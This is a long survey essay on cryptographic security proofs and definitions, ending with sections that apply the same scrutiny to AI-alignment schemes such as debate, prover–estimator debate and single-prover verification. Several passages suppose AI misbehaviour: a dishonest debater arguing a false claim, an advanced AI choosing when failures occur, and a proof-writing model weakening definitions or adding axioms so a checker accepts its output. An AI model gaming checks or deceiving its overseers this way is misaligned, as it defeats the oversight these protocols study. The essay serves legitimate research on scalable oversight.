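Besides the security of the specification, Almeida and colleagues proved that two implementations compute exactly what the specification requires, and that their running time does not depend on secret data. The security theorems therefore carry over to these implementations. Both are written in Jasmin, a language for fast low-level code. One is a reference version, and the other uses the AVX2 vector instructions of Intel and AMD processors.

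The security proof spans six files and more than 7,000 lines, not counting the proofs about the implementations. The accompanying files list where each theorem is, and the line numbers of the last theorems listed in those six files add up to 7,278. Anyone can recheck all the proofs with one command. The download includes a modified version of EasyCrypt and instructions for installing three external solvers, so anyone who relies on the result also trusts this software.

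Barbosa, Kannwischer and colleagues (2025) report that others have given alternative proofs of ML-KEM's IND-CPA security and correctness. They consider it crucial to validate the designs of widely deployed schemes at this level, and make the same argument for FrodoKEM, another lattice-based scheme, which ISO has approved for standardisation.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, so it would have caught some but not all of the errors in published proofs. Formalizing the original OAEP argument in EasyCrypt would have meant proving that the adversary's list of hash queries contains the r behind every valid ciphertext, which is false once the adversary holds the challenge. The OCB2 proof used a theorem that applies only when separate kinds of cipher calls use separate masks, and EasyCrypt would have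 required a proof of that condition. The proof for the batch test of RSA signatures didn't state the condition that all messages differ, and without it one step would have been impossible to prove.

The Bluetooth proof is different because Lindell's model did not match the real devices. A checker would have accepted a correct proof about the model, and the attack on the devices would still have worked. Similarly, a machine-checked reduction for SIKE would have remained valid after Castryck and Decru solved the underlying problem.

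People therefore have to compare the formal specification of ML-KEM with the text of NIST's standard, decide whether IND-CCA is the right goal for the application, and judge the hardness assumption. The theorem about the two Jasmin implementations does not cover a product that runs other code. Proving that running time is independent of secrets does not rule out attacks that measure a chip's power consumption.

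The Dilithium theorem assumes the hardness of a version of learning with errors and of a problem called SelfTargetMSIS. In SelfTargetMSIS, the solver receives a random matrix and must find a short vector and a message such that one entry of the vector equals the hash of the message together with the matrix-vector product. This is close to what a forger has to do. Damgård asked whether an assumption is simple, natural and well studied, and a referee should ask this about SelfTargetMSIS even though EasyCrypt accepts every line of the proof.

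### What conferences require

The IACR rules and conference calls discussed earlier contain no request for machine-checked proofs, so authors who provide them do so by choice. PQCrypto 2026 even lets reviewers leave long proofs unread. Barbosa and colleagues argue for computer-aided proofs of schemes that are candidates for standards.

Some IACR conferences also review artifacts, which are the software, data and other materials behind a paper. IACR's *EUROCRYPT 2026 Artifacts* (2026) lists sixteen papers with artifacts and includes formal verification in its examples of relevant software. Reviewers check whether the material works and whether others could reuse it. Where possible, they run open-source software to see whether it produces the outputs needed to assess the paper's results. They do not reproduce the experiments or verify the paper's scientific claims.

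Running the software establishes more for a machine-checked proof than for an experiment, because a successful run shows that the formal theorem follows from its stated assumptions. But the formal theorem may not be the one the paper claims. A file could leave a lemma as an unproved axiom, or define a weaker game than the paper describes, and still run without an error. Someone therefore has to read the theorem, its axioms and its definitions, but the rules for artifact review do not assign that job to anyone.

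### Easier tools and machine-written proofs

A proof of several thousand lines is too much work for most papers. ProofFrog, which Ross Evans, Matthew McKague and Douglas Stebila introduced in 2025, is meant to reduce the effort. The user writes the games and reductions in a language that resembles C and lists them in order, much as in a proof on paper. The tool then rewrites neighbouring games into a standard form and checks whether the results match. The user does not have to state relations between variables, as EasyCrypt requires, but the tool can confirm that two games are equivalent only if its rewriting rules bring them to the same form.

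Other researchers work in Lean, a general proof assistant with a large library of mathematics. Devon Tuma and Nicholas Hopper's library VCVio represents programs that query oracles and contains a verified version of the forking lemma, which the rewinding argument for Fiat–Shamir signatures relies on. The 2026 paper *Game Hopping in Lean*, cited earlier, brings the game-based method to Lean.

Language models can already write Lean proofs of mathematical theorems, and security proofs have a similar form. A checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a referee could know that a model's proof is valid without reading thousands of lines. This would help with the problem the IACR board discussed, that a wrong proof in fluent prose takes a lot of work to detect. But a model that can't prove a theorem might instead weaken a definition or add a convenient axiom, and the checker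 would accept the result. A referee can have the software list the axioms, but still has to read the definitions as carefully as those in a paper written by hand.

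## How the common proof format changed definitions

A proof is only as useful as the definition it meets, whether a person or a program checks it. Cryptographic definitions have become more precise and more demanding since 1982. Someone who credits the proof format with this improvement can give four reasons:

1. An author who wants to prove a scheme secure has to write down what the adversary may do and when it wins.
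2. Researchers can compare definitions that share a form. They either prove that one implies another or build a scheme that meets one and fails the other.
3. Later proofs use a definition as an assumption, so people who build on it find out whether it is strong enough.
4. Referees can reject a security claim that has no definition.

### Kerberos and the key-exchange model

Rogaway asked at IBM what problem Kerberos solved because he wanted a definition. In the core of Kerberos, three parties exchange six messages to give two of them, who share no key, a short-lived session key. Rogaway and Bellare read every paper they could find on it, and none defined the goal. Rogaway told Jeff Schiller, a leading figure behind Kerberos, that it might be trivial to break even with semantically secure encryption, because encryption was not the right tool for establishing identity. Schiller apparently then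 called Rogaway's former supervisor, Micali, to complain about Rogaway.

Three parties were too complicated to start with. Ray Bird and colleagues at IBM had just published a paper on two parties who already share a key and want to confirm each other's identity. It contained no definitions, but it drew attention to the fact that one party may run several sessions at once, so an attacker can feed messages from one session into another. Bellare and Rogaway's model, which they presented in 1993, therefore treats each session of each party as a separate oracle, called an instance. Instances never talk to each other directly. The adversary carries all the messages and can change, delay, replay or invent them. It has four kinds of query:

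| Query | What the adversary receives |
|---|---|
| Send | An instance's reply to a message of the adversary's choice |
| Reveal | The session key that an instance holds |
| Corrupt | A party's long-term keys and the private state of its instances |
| Test | An instance's session key or a random key, depending on a hidden coin toss |

The adversary must work out which kind of key Test returned, and its advantage is defined much as in the IND-CPA game. So far, though, the definition makes every protocol insecure, because the adversary can use Reveal on the instance it tests. Forbidding that is not enough, because the protocol is meant to give two instances the same key, and the adversary can use Reveal on the other instance.

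The definition therefore has to specify which instances are partners. An instance is fresh if the adversary has not used Reveal on it or its partner and has not corrupted either party. Only a Test on a fresh instance counts. Bellare, Rogaway and their co-authors changed the definition of partners twice. In 1993 two instances were partners if their records of the conversation matched. A 1995 paper required only that some function for pairing instances exist, a choice that Rogaway regretted almost immediately. From 2000 they used an explicit session identifier, which the protocol produces.

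The 1995 version also required Test to be the adversary's last query. Charles Rackoff soon found an example showing that this made the definition too weak for some applications that use the session key. In a toy protocol with this problem, a party with a session key tells anyone who sends it a string whether that string is the key. An adversary that must stop after Test cannot exploit this, but an eavesdropper can if an application XORs the key with a message that is either "hold" or "sell". The eavesdropper XORs the ciphertext with each word to get two candidate keys, sends one to the party, and learns the message from the answer. Removing the restriction solved the problem.

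Writing the definition as a game forced researchers to define partners, but did not show them how. Rackoff found the other flaw by asking what happens when someone uses the key, as we would expect from the third reason. By 2016 many papers had used the model, and researchers had analysed or refined Kerberos, SSH and TLS with it.

### Semantic security and indistinguishability

The equivalence of semantic security and indistinguishability is the oldest comparison between definitions in the field. Let f(m) be a property of a message m that an efficient algorithm can compute, such as whether m contains a certain word. Suppose m is drawn from a known distribution over messages of equal length, and some algorithm A can work out f(m) from an encryption of m with probability p. An IND-CPA adversary B can use A as follows.

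1. B draws two messages m and m′ independently from the distribution, and submits M₀ = m′ and M₁ = m.
2. B passes the challenge ciphertext to A, which returns a guess.
3. B outputs 1 if the guess equals f(m), and 0 otherwise.

If b = 1, the ciphertext contains m, so B outputs 1 with probability p. If b = 0, it contains the unrelated message m′, and A's guess equals f(m) with some other probability p₀. So

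Adv(B) = p − p₀,

which must be insignificant if the scheme is IND-CPA secure. But anyone can guess f(m) with probability p₀ without the ciphertext, by drawing an m′, encrypting it and running A on the result. The ciphertext of m therefore gave A no significant help, as semantic security requires.

Conversely, suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of M₀ and M₁ apart with advantage ε. If a message is equally likely to be either, the adversary can use the ciphertext to guess correctly which one it is with probability ½ + ε/2. Without the ciphertext nobody can do better than ½, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

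As a result, authors can prove the property that is easier to work with and claim the one that is easier to understand. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) also mentions a third definition, which Yao based on a computational version of entropy. Micali, Rackoff and Robert Sloan showed that it too is equivalent to suitable versions of the original. The three definitions started from different intuitions, so their equivalence is some evidence that they do not merely reflect one author's choices.

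### The map of 1998

By the late 1990s there were many definitions of secure public-key encryption, and it was unclear how they were related. Bellare and colleagues, following a suggestion by Naor, described each as a combination of a goal and an attack. The goals are indistinguishability (IND) and non-malleability (NM). Non-malleability means that an adversary holding a ciphertext cannot produce a different one whose message is related to the original message, for example larger by 1. In a chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), the adversary has only the public key. In the weaker chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA1), it can also request decryptions until it receives the challenge ciphertext. In the stronger one (CCA2), which the IND-CCA game uses, it can keep requesting decryptions afterwards, except of the challenge itself.

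There are six combinations and therefore 30 ordered pairs. Bellare and colleagues settled all of them with a few proofs and three counterexamples:

| A scheme that is secure in this sense | is also secure in these senses |
|---|---|
| IND-CCA2 or NM-CCA2 | all the others |
| NM-CCA1 | IND-CCA1, NM-CPA, IND-CPA |
| IND-CCA1 | IND-CPA |
| NM-CPA | IND-CPA |
| IND-CPA | none of the others |

A counterexample shows that IND-CCA1 does not imply even the weakest kind of non-malleability. It modifies any IND-CCA1 secure scheme so that the sender encrypts both the message x and its bitwise complement and sends the two ciphertexts side by side. The receiver decrypts the first and ignores the second. An adversary that swaps the two ciphertexts has a valid encryption of the complement of x without knowing x. For a random k-bit message, its advantage in the non-malleability game is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

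The new scheme is still IND-CCA1 secure. The proof uses two game hops, each of which replaces an encryption of one message with an encryption of the other in one half of the challenge. The reduction for each hop can answer decryption queries by sending the first half of each ciphertext to its own decryption oracle, because all the queries come before the challenge. The scheme is not CCA2 secure, because the adversary can swap the halves of the challenge and request the decryption of the result.

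This example also suggests why IND-CCA2 implies NM-CCA2. If an adversary can turn the challenge into a ciphertext of a related message, it can have that ciphertext decrypted and learn something about the original. Bellare and colleagues concluded that "chosen-ciphertext attack" should from then on mean the adaptive kind, CCA2. IND-CCA2 was also better suited to protocol design, and the designers of SIKE and Kyber later chose it as their goal.

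The comparison required definitions that shared a common form. Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor had defined non-malleability by requiring a simulator, an algorithm that does as well as the adversary without seeing the ciphertext. Bellare and colleagues rewrote this definition as a game that involves only the adversary, and Bellare and Amit Sahai showed that the two versions are equivalent.

Later work found further distinctions between security notions. *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Phan and Pointcheval, 2004) showed that no number of decryption queries before the challenge can replace queries after it, or vice versa. The name IND-CCA was also ambiguous. *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions* (Rogaway and Zhang, 2018) cites a finding by Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz that researchers had used four versions without always being clear which one they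 meant.

The four versions of the most-used definition in public-key encryption differ in how they enforce the rule against decrypting the challenge ciphertext. Some also disqualify an adversary that requested the decryption of that ciphertext before it became the challenge. Only two of the four are equivalent to each other. Rogaway and Zhang propose not counting a win if it relies on an answer that the adversary could already have worked out from its earlier queries and the fact that decryption reverses encryption. The precise format didn't prevent confusion about the definition, but it let people identify the confusion exactly and settle which versions were equivalent.

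### Authenticated encryption

Referees can ask for a definition only if they notice that one is missing. Senders usually want both privacy and authenticity, and by the 1990s cryptographers had a definition for each. They assumed that anyone who wanted both should just encrypt the message and add a tag. However, some ways of combining the two are insecure even when the encryption and the tag are each secure. Rogaway reports that nobody published a definition of the combined goal until 2000, although everything needed for one had long been available.

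Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency (NSA) proposed a fast scheme for the combined goal, called dual counter mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and Pompiliu Donescu, Virgil Gligor and David Wagner also broke it right away. Rogaway says he is not skilled at attacks and credits the definition, which specified exactly what counted as a break. Experience may also have helped, since he and Gligor had both just worked on schemes of the same kind. Nobody knows how he would have done with that experience but without the definition.

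The earlier definition of shared-key encryption, which Bellare, Anand Desai, Eron Jokipii and Rogaway published in 1997, had problems that became clear only when people used it. It covered only privacy, but users also expected authenticity, as the designers of Kerberos had. It had no place for a message header that routers must read and the receiver must authenticate. It also relied on fresh random bits, which implementers often fail to supply. In the newer form, authenticated encryption with associated data, encryption is deterministic and takes a key, a nonce, a header and a message. Decryption returns either the message or a rejection. TLS 1.3 allows only schemes of this kind, including AES-GCM.

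### SSH: a correct proof and an incomplete model

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers. Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre showed that the standard version's packet encryption was theoretically insecure, then proved that several small modifications met a definition of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. One modification, SSH-$NPC, uses CBC mode with a fresh random starting value for every packet. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) described attacks on the version in use that would also work against a natural implementation of SSH-$NPC.

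An SSH packet begins with a four-byte length, which the sender encrypts along with the rest. The receiver has to decrypt the first block to find out how much data to wait for, and can only check the authentication tag once all of it has arrived.

1. The attacker records a ciphertext block c whose plaintext it wants, along with the block c′ that came before it.
2. It sends c as the first block of a new packet. The receiver decrypts it and reads the first 32 bits as a length.
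3. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time. Once the receiver has as much data as that length requires, it checks the tag, finds it wrong and reports an error.
4. The amount of data sent reveals the length. In CBC mode the receiver's result was D(c) XOR V, where D is the block cipher's decryption and V is the packet's starting value. The original plaintext was D(c) XOR c′. XORing the length with the first 32 bits of V and c′ therefore gives the first 32 bits of the plaintext.

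This attack always succeeds against a receiver that accepts any length, after about 2²⁷ blocks on average. OpenSSH and its derivatives made up more than 80% of implementations, and OpenSSH rejected implausible lengths at once. This reduced the chance of recovering 32 bits to about 2⁻¹⁸ per attempt, and a failed attempt ended the connection. The attack is therefore practical only against a client that keeps reconnecting and sending the same secret.

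SSH-$NPC would be easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker can choose the starting value. To distinguish two messages, the attacker chooses them so that the second block starts with a length of zero in one and a valid length in the other. It then sends the first two ciphertext blocks back as the starting value and first block of a new packet. The receiver closes the connection if the length is zero and waits for more data if it is valid, so the attacker's advantage is 1.

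The proof for SSH-$NPC was correct, but its model has no length field, and its decryption algorithm receives a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or a single error symbol. Albrecht and colleagues note that even encrypt-then-MAC, a standard way to achieve security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, would fail if receivers had to decrypt the length first.

In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) wrote that the attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. They built a new model in which the receiver's behaviour can depend on what it has decrypted so far, and used it to analyse SSH with counter-mode encryption. The new definition has the same form as the old one, but they had to learn what to put in it from the SSH standard and the OpenSSH code.

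### Approximate homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on ciphertexts without decrypting them, such as averaging encrypted medical data. In 2017 Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues introduced a scheme for approximate numbers, now called CKKS. They proved it IND-CPA secure if a version of learning with errors is hard. In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that an attacker who sees some decrypted results can recover the secret key.

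A simplified version works with numbers mod q, where CKKS uses polynomials. The secret key is s. To encrypt m, the sender picks a random a and a small error e and sends

(a, b), where b = m + e − a·s mod q.

The receiver computes b + a·s, which is m + e. Earlier schemes then rounded away e to recover m exactly. CKKS treats e like the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic and returns m + e.

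If q = 97, s = 5, a = 10, m = 20 and e = 1, then b = 21 − 50 = 68 mod 97, and the receiver gets 68 + 50 = 21 mod 97. An attacker who sees the ciphertext (10, 68) and the result 21 computes 21 − 68 = 50 mod 97 and divides by 10 to get s = 5. If the scheme had rounded the result to 20, the same calculation would have given a wrong key, and with real parameters the attacker would have to guess thousands of errors like e at once to correct it.

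The adversary in the IND-CPA game never sees a decrypted result. For an exact scheme this makes no difference, because an adversary that chose the messages can compute the result of any calculation on them. In CKKS, the decrypted result also contains an error that depends on the key. Li and Micciancio used this error to recover keys from several widely used libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL. The attack is passive, since the attacker doesn't have to tamper with ciphertexts and needs only results that the key's owner might share anyway.

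Li and Micciancio then proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA^D. The adversary submits pairs of messages, requests calculations on the ciphertexts, and can ask for a decryption whenever the exact calculation would give the same result for the left and right messages. For exact schemes, the new definition is equivalent to IND-CPA. They also defined variants and proved implications and separations among them, as Bellare and colleagues had done in 1998. In 2022 Li, Micciancio, Mark Schultz and Jessica Sorrell proved that CKKS meets the new definition if the receiver adds enough random noise to each result before sharing it.

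In 2024 two groups used the new definition to attack schemes that were supposed to be exact. The equivalence with IND-CPA assumes correct decryption, but some implementations decrypted incorrectly with a small but noticeable probability, and those failures revealed information about the key.

### Taste and unexamined assumptions

In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012), Rogaway argues that people invent definitions rather than discover them, and that a field's culture largely determines which ones they invent. He calls this view constructionism. Goldreich takes the opposite, realist view that cryptographic research is part of science.

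Rogaway's evidence includes his own 1997 definition of encryption. He and his co-authors never considered making encryption deterministic or including authenticity in it, because they saw no alternative to Goldwasser and Micali's form. Another example is collision resistance, the requirement that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. A function like SHA-1 has more inputs than outputs, so collisions must exist. A two-line program that prints one must therefore exist too, even if nobody knows how to write it. This makes the statement "no efficient algorithm finds a collision" false for every fixed hash function.

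Theorists had known since the 1980s that for any fixed hash function, a program that prints a collision exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. They responded by defining families of hash functions, with a public key selecting each member. But SHA-1 has no key. In 2006 Rogaway pointed out that theorems could cover unkeyed functions if they gave an explicit procedure for turning any attack on the scheme into a collision, just as the CBC-MAC theorem turns any forgery attack into an attack on AES. Theorists had treated the need for families as a fact about hash functions, but it came from how they stated theorems.

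Shared taste also affected which problems referees saw. Researchers had studied protocols like Kerberos for years with logical methods descended from the Dolev–Yao model, but few of them belonged to the cryptographic community that Rogaway knew. He thinks cryptographers did not regard such models as real cryptography and felt the work did not belong at their conferences. Enforcing a format helps referees reject vague claims, but it can also exclude people who know about a problem that nobody has defined.

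### Features that proofs do not use

Koblitz and Menezes worry that designers remove features that a proof does not use, as the designer of HMQV did with the check on public keys. If the model leaves out an attack, the feature that prevents it plays no part in the proof and looks like wasted computation. A gap in the definition can therefore lead designers to make a scheme less secure than it was before anyone analysed it.

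In a 2011 paper on security definitions, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that even elegant definitions omit many kinds of attack. For example, the standard definition of a secure signature requires that no adversary can sign a new message in someone else's name. It does not prevent an attacker from creating a new key pair under which Alice's signature on a message also appears to be the attacker's. In 1999 Simon Blake-Wilson and Menezes had used this against a key-exchange protocol, so that Bob shares a key with Alice while believing that he shares it with the attacker. The signatures still meet the standard definition, but the protocol needs a property that the definition does not include.

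### Simulation-based definitions

An alternative to game-based definitions grew out of work on zero-knowledge proofs by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that two networks, G₀ and G₁, are the same except for the names of their nodes, without revealing how the names correspond. The prover sends H, a randomly renamed copy of G₀. The verifier picks one of the two networks at random, and the prover shows how H matches it. If G₀ and G₁ differ in more than their nodes' names, the prover fails each round with probability at least 1/2, so its chance of passing 100 rounds is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

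The proof that the verifier learns nothing else uses a simulator. The simulator guesses the verifier's choice in advance, makes H from the corresponding network, and starts the round again if the guess was wrong. The resulting record looks exactly like a real conversation, even though the simulator does not know how G₀ and G₁ match. The verifier could therefore have computed alone anything it can compute after talking to the prover.

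General frameworks, such as Ran Canetti's universal composability, extend this to any task. A definition consists of an ideal version of the task in which a trusted party does the work, and a protocol is secure if a simulator can reproduce in the ideal version anything that an adversary does in the real one. The definition doesn't need a list of trivial wins, such as revealing a partner's key, because the ideal version determines what the adversary may learn. A protocol that meets such a definition also remains secure when it runs alongside others, so designers can analyse complex systems in parts.

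Rogaway called these frameworks probably the most important definitional work of their time, but he found the definitions long and often hard to understand. For tasks such as key distribution, the simulator seemed to him a technical device that matched no intuition about the goal. He was also unsure whether an ideal voting protocol could express the requirement that voters be unable to prove how they voted. The definitions can also be too strict. In 2001 Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that, without some trusted setup, no two-party protocol meets the universally composable definition of commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope.

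### Did the format cause the improvement?

The format clearly caused some of the improvement. The 1998 map and the finding that the four versions of IND-CCA are not all equivalent both depend on proofs about games, so neither could exist without a common form. Repairs also became easier. Rackoff's counterexample led to the removal of one restriction, and Li and Micciancio added one oracle to an existing game.

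The format is harder to credit with the ideas in the new definitions. The idea of separate sessions came from Bird's group at IBM, and the need to authenticate headers came from network protocols. Albrecht and colleagues found the problem with SSH's length field by studying the standard and the OpenSSH code. In each case someone had to look outside the existing definition to see what was missing. The correct proofs for SSH-$NPC and CKKS may even have delayed the discovery of problems by making the question of security look settled, though nobody can show how quickly people would have found the problems without those proofs.

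Reductions may also matter less than the definitions that come with them. Rogaway thinks definitions would be worth having even if nobody used them in proofs, because they help people find attacks and clarify what they are arguing about. He broke dual counter mode without a theorem, using only a statement of what an authenticated-encryption scheme must prevent.

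## Theorem-style arguments in AI alignment

Alignment researchers have begun to publish definitions and theorems of their own, and a referee can ask about them what earlier sections asked about encryption schemes:

1. Does the paper state its goal as a game? Readers should be able to tell what the adversary may do and when it wins.
2. Is the assumption separate and open to attack? People should be able to try to refute it without studying the scheme.
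3. Does any violation yield a break of the assumption? In cryptography, the reduction guarantees this.
4. Is there a number? Users need to know what the theorem guarantees at the sizes they will use.
5. Can a referee check the paper as it stands? That takes a complete proof, on paper or in a file that a computer can verify.

The ElGamal proof does well on all five, although its assumption is only partly separate from the scheme.

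### Debate between two models

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their work, but some of that work is too long or complicated for people to judge. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI models to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge.

The mathematical version of the debate proposal is a kind of interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. Suppose debater A claims that a computation of about a million steps outputs 1.

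1. A states what the computer's memory contains halfway through.
2. Debater B says which half contains a mistake.
3. They do the same with that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left.
4. The judge checks that step.

If A's claim is false, in every round at least one half contains a mistake, so a B that can carry out the computation itself always wins. If A's claim is true and A answers honestly, every step B can reach is correct. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, this method covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

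Adi Shamir had already proved that a single prover can convince a verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, but his method needs a precise mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so theorists model it as an oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that query an oracle. The debate theorem remains true because the judge only has to ask the oracle one question, at the end.

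### The doubly-efficient debate theorem

Real AI models can't perform exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, while a dishonest one may still have unlimited power. A argues for "yes", B argues for "no", and a verifier V decides. For some c above ½ and s below ½, the definition requires that

- if the correct answer is yes and A is honest, V accepts with probability at least c, whatever B does;
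- if the correct answer is no and B is honest, V accepts with probability at most s, whatever A does.

The debate protocol is a security game with the dishonest debater as the adversary. In the simplest case, people always give the same answer to the same question. Debater A writes out all T steps of the computation, debater B names one step, and the verifier V checks only that step. If A's final answer is wrong, some step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by redoing the computation in time roughly proportional to T. The proof needs no hardness assumption, so within its model the guarantee is stronger than ElGamal's.

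But human judgement varies, so in the main theorem each question has a probability that a person would answer yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The debaters follow a written plan that includes excluding studies with clear methodological flaws. A might state that three quarters of raters would find such a flaw in one study. B can stop the debate at any step it disputes. V then puts that question to many raters, and A wins if its estimate is close to the share who find a flaw.

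The theorem requires that, for some number K, changing the probability of a yes to each question by at most δ changes the probability that the plan ends in a yes by less than Kδ. Under this condition, any problem that the plan solves in T steps has a debate that the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. The honest debaters' work grows as K²T log T, while the number of human judgements grows as K² and does not depend on T.

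Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a constant amount of human judgement, but they do not calculate the constant. If B stops the debate, V samples 192 · d² · log 100 human judgements, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, as for a plan that asks one question and repeats the answer, that is about 20 million judgements with a natural logarithm. A tighter analysis would probably lower the figure a great deal, but a referee used to concrete bounds would still ask for the figure.

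The value of K matters even more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce the problem with a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. For a contract with 1,000 clauses, K is about 1,000, because small doubts about each clause add up. The formula then gives 20 trillion judgements, although people could just read the 1,000 clauses. Asking several raters about each clause and taking the majority answer makes K much smaller, provided their errors are independent.

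The theorem is unusually easy to check because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved it in Lean. They did so mainly to learn Lean, and the Lean version differs in some details and constants. They advise anyone in doubt to trust the Lean constants.

### What the theorem leaves to training

The proof describes the honest A and B as algorithms, but a developer has two trained models. During training, the models play against each other and human raters answer V's questions. The models cannot consult the raters, so they predict what a rater would say. After training, no people take part, and the developer trusts A's answer unless B objects.

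The theorem therefore helps only if the models predict human judgement accurately on any question that might come up, and if training leads them to the honest strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether approximate predictions would be enough, and what happens if the raters are wrong. The theorem defines the correct answer as the one that the plan and the raters produce.

Suppose a deployed A gives a wrong answer and B does not object. A cryptographic reduction would turn such a failure into a solution to a hard problem. Here, the developer learns only that training did not produce the honest B that the theorem assumes. The theorem still holds, and nobody has stated the claim that training will produce an honest B precisely enough for others to test it in advance.

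### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step of an argument takes a lot of work. A shorter debate lets debater A divide a claim into smaller ones and debater B choose which to dispute. Irving and his co-authors assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Beth Barnes described a problem with this assumption in 2020 and called it "obfuscated arguments."

Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and debater A claims that x is prime. A divides the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that x is not prime, so they know that one of these claims is false. But debater B can identify the false claim only by locating a factor, and the security of RSA depends on nobody being able to do that.

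This argument has the form of a cryptographic reduction. If some B reliably won such debates, anyone could factor x by playing A's part against it, which only requires halving the interval each round. For a 2,048-bit x, B's choices would lead to a factor after about 1,024 rounds. These short debates are therefore unsound if factoring is hard, even when both debaters know the right answer.

### Prover–estimator debate

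In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), B no longer has to find the mistake. A divides a claim into q subclaims, and B gives a probability for each. A then chooses a subclaim to divide further and says whether B's probability for it is too high or too low. This repeats for d levels, and a human judges the last claim. At each level, A earns a reward if it correctly predicted the direction of an inconsistency in B's estimates.

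In the example with primes, B can say that each of the q intervals has a 1/q chance of containing the factor. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't point to a probability that is noticeably wrong.

The main result on training requires that some available version of A can answer every subclaim correctly and that the division into subclaims is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρδ, for a fixed number ρ. If a claim depends on eight true subclaims and the combined answer stays correct unless at least four are answered wrongly, ρ is 2. If all eight must be answered correctly, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is 8.

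Suppose both conditions hold except on a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the inputs. Then, whenever A's strategy is close to the best one against a B that responds almost optimally, A answers correctly on more than a 1 − 5ε share of the inputs. Here "close" and "almost" mean that each player falls short of its best payoff by less than ε/ρ^(d+1).

To guarantee 95% correct answers with ρ = 2, q = 8 and d = 10, ε has to be 0.01, and ε/ρ^(d+1) is 1/204,800. The conditions may fail on at most about one input in 200,000, and training must bring both debaters within about five millionths of their best payoffs. The bound on B's size is proportional to q · 2³ᑫ · n · d² · (ρ^(d+1)/ε)², where n is the length of the input. Without the constant factor, this comes to 5.6 × 10²⁰ calls to A for each bit of input, although the whole tree of subclaims has only about a billion leaves. The method takes less computation than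 checking the whole tree only if the debate is much deeper and ρ² is smaller than q.

The proof builds B by a long series of corrections, each requiring the right answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure, but the resulting B is still of limited size. Bellare's HMAC reduction was non-uniform in the same way. A referee can accept that a good estimator exists and still ask why training would find it.

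Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from A's average payoff whether training has worked. The payoff is informative only if B is close to its best response, because a dishonest A can also score well against a weak B.

The guarantee is also an average over a fixed distribution of inputs, whereas the adversary in a security game chooses its own inputs. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute writes that learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, but that in the worst case for safety, an advanced AI controls when they occur. A model that is right 95% of the time could be wrong in the cases that matter most.

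The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities of the subclaims, but the proof needed the probability of each subclaim taken separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors. As with OAEP, the error was found only after publication, but others could locate it because the claim was precise.

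### A single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. They go back to a single prover, even though no single-prover method can work for every computation that queries an oracle. For example, if a computation outputs 1 when an odd number of the oracle's million answers are yes, one false answer changes the output, so the verifier would have to check them all.

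They therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that the output stays the same if at most a small share of the answers change. This makes it possible to catch a dishonest prover with spot checks. If changing 1% of the answers cannot affect the output, the prover has to falsify more than 1% to change it, and 500 random checks miss every false answer with probability below 1%. The full protocol is more complicated because later questions can depend on earlier answers, so the prover has to commit itself at the start.

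Chen and colleagues give four protocols, two of which are secure even against provers with unlimited computing power. The other two need fewer checks but are secure only against provers that run in polynomial time, the usual assumption in cryptography. In all four, a badly trained or dishonest model is unlikely to convince the verifier of a false result, so the developer relies on training only to get a useful prover. In debate, the developer also relies on training to produce an honest opponent.

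Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, since an output that changes when a few fallible raters change their minds means little anyway. But whether the assumption holds depends on the task, and the protocols confirm only that the model followed the written computation, not that the computation expresses what people want.

### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, works on a related problem by looking for counterexamples. Suppose a model that predicts what a security camera will show foresees that a thief will tamper with the camera. ARC wants to train the model to report the tampering even though the predicted picture looks fine. In ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail.

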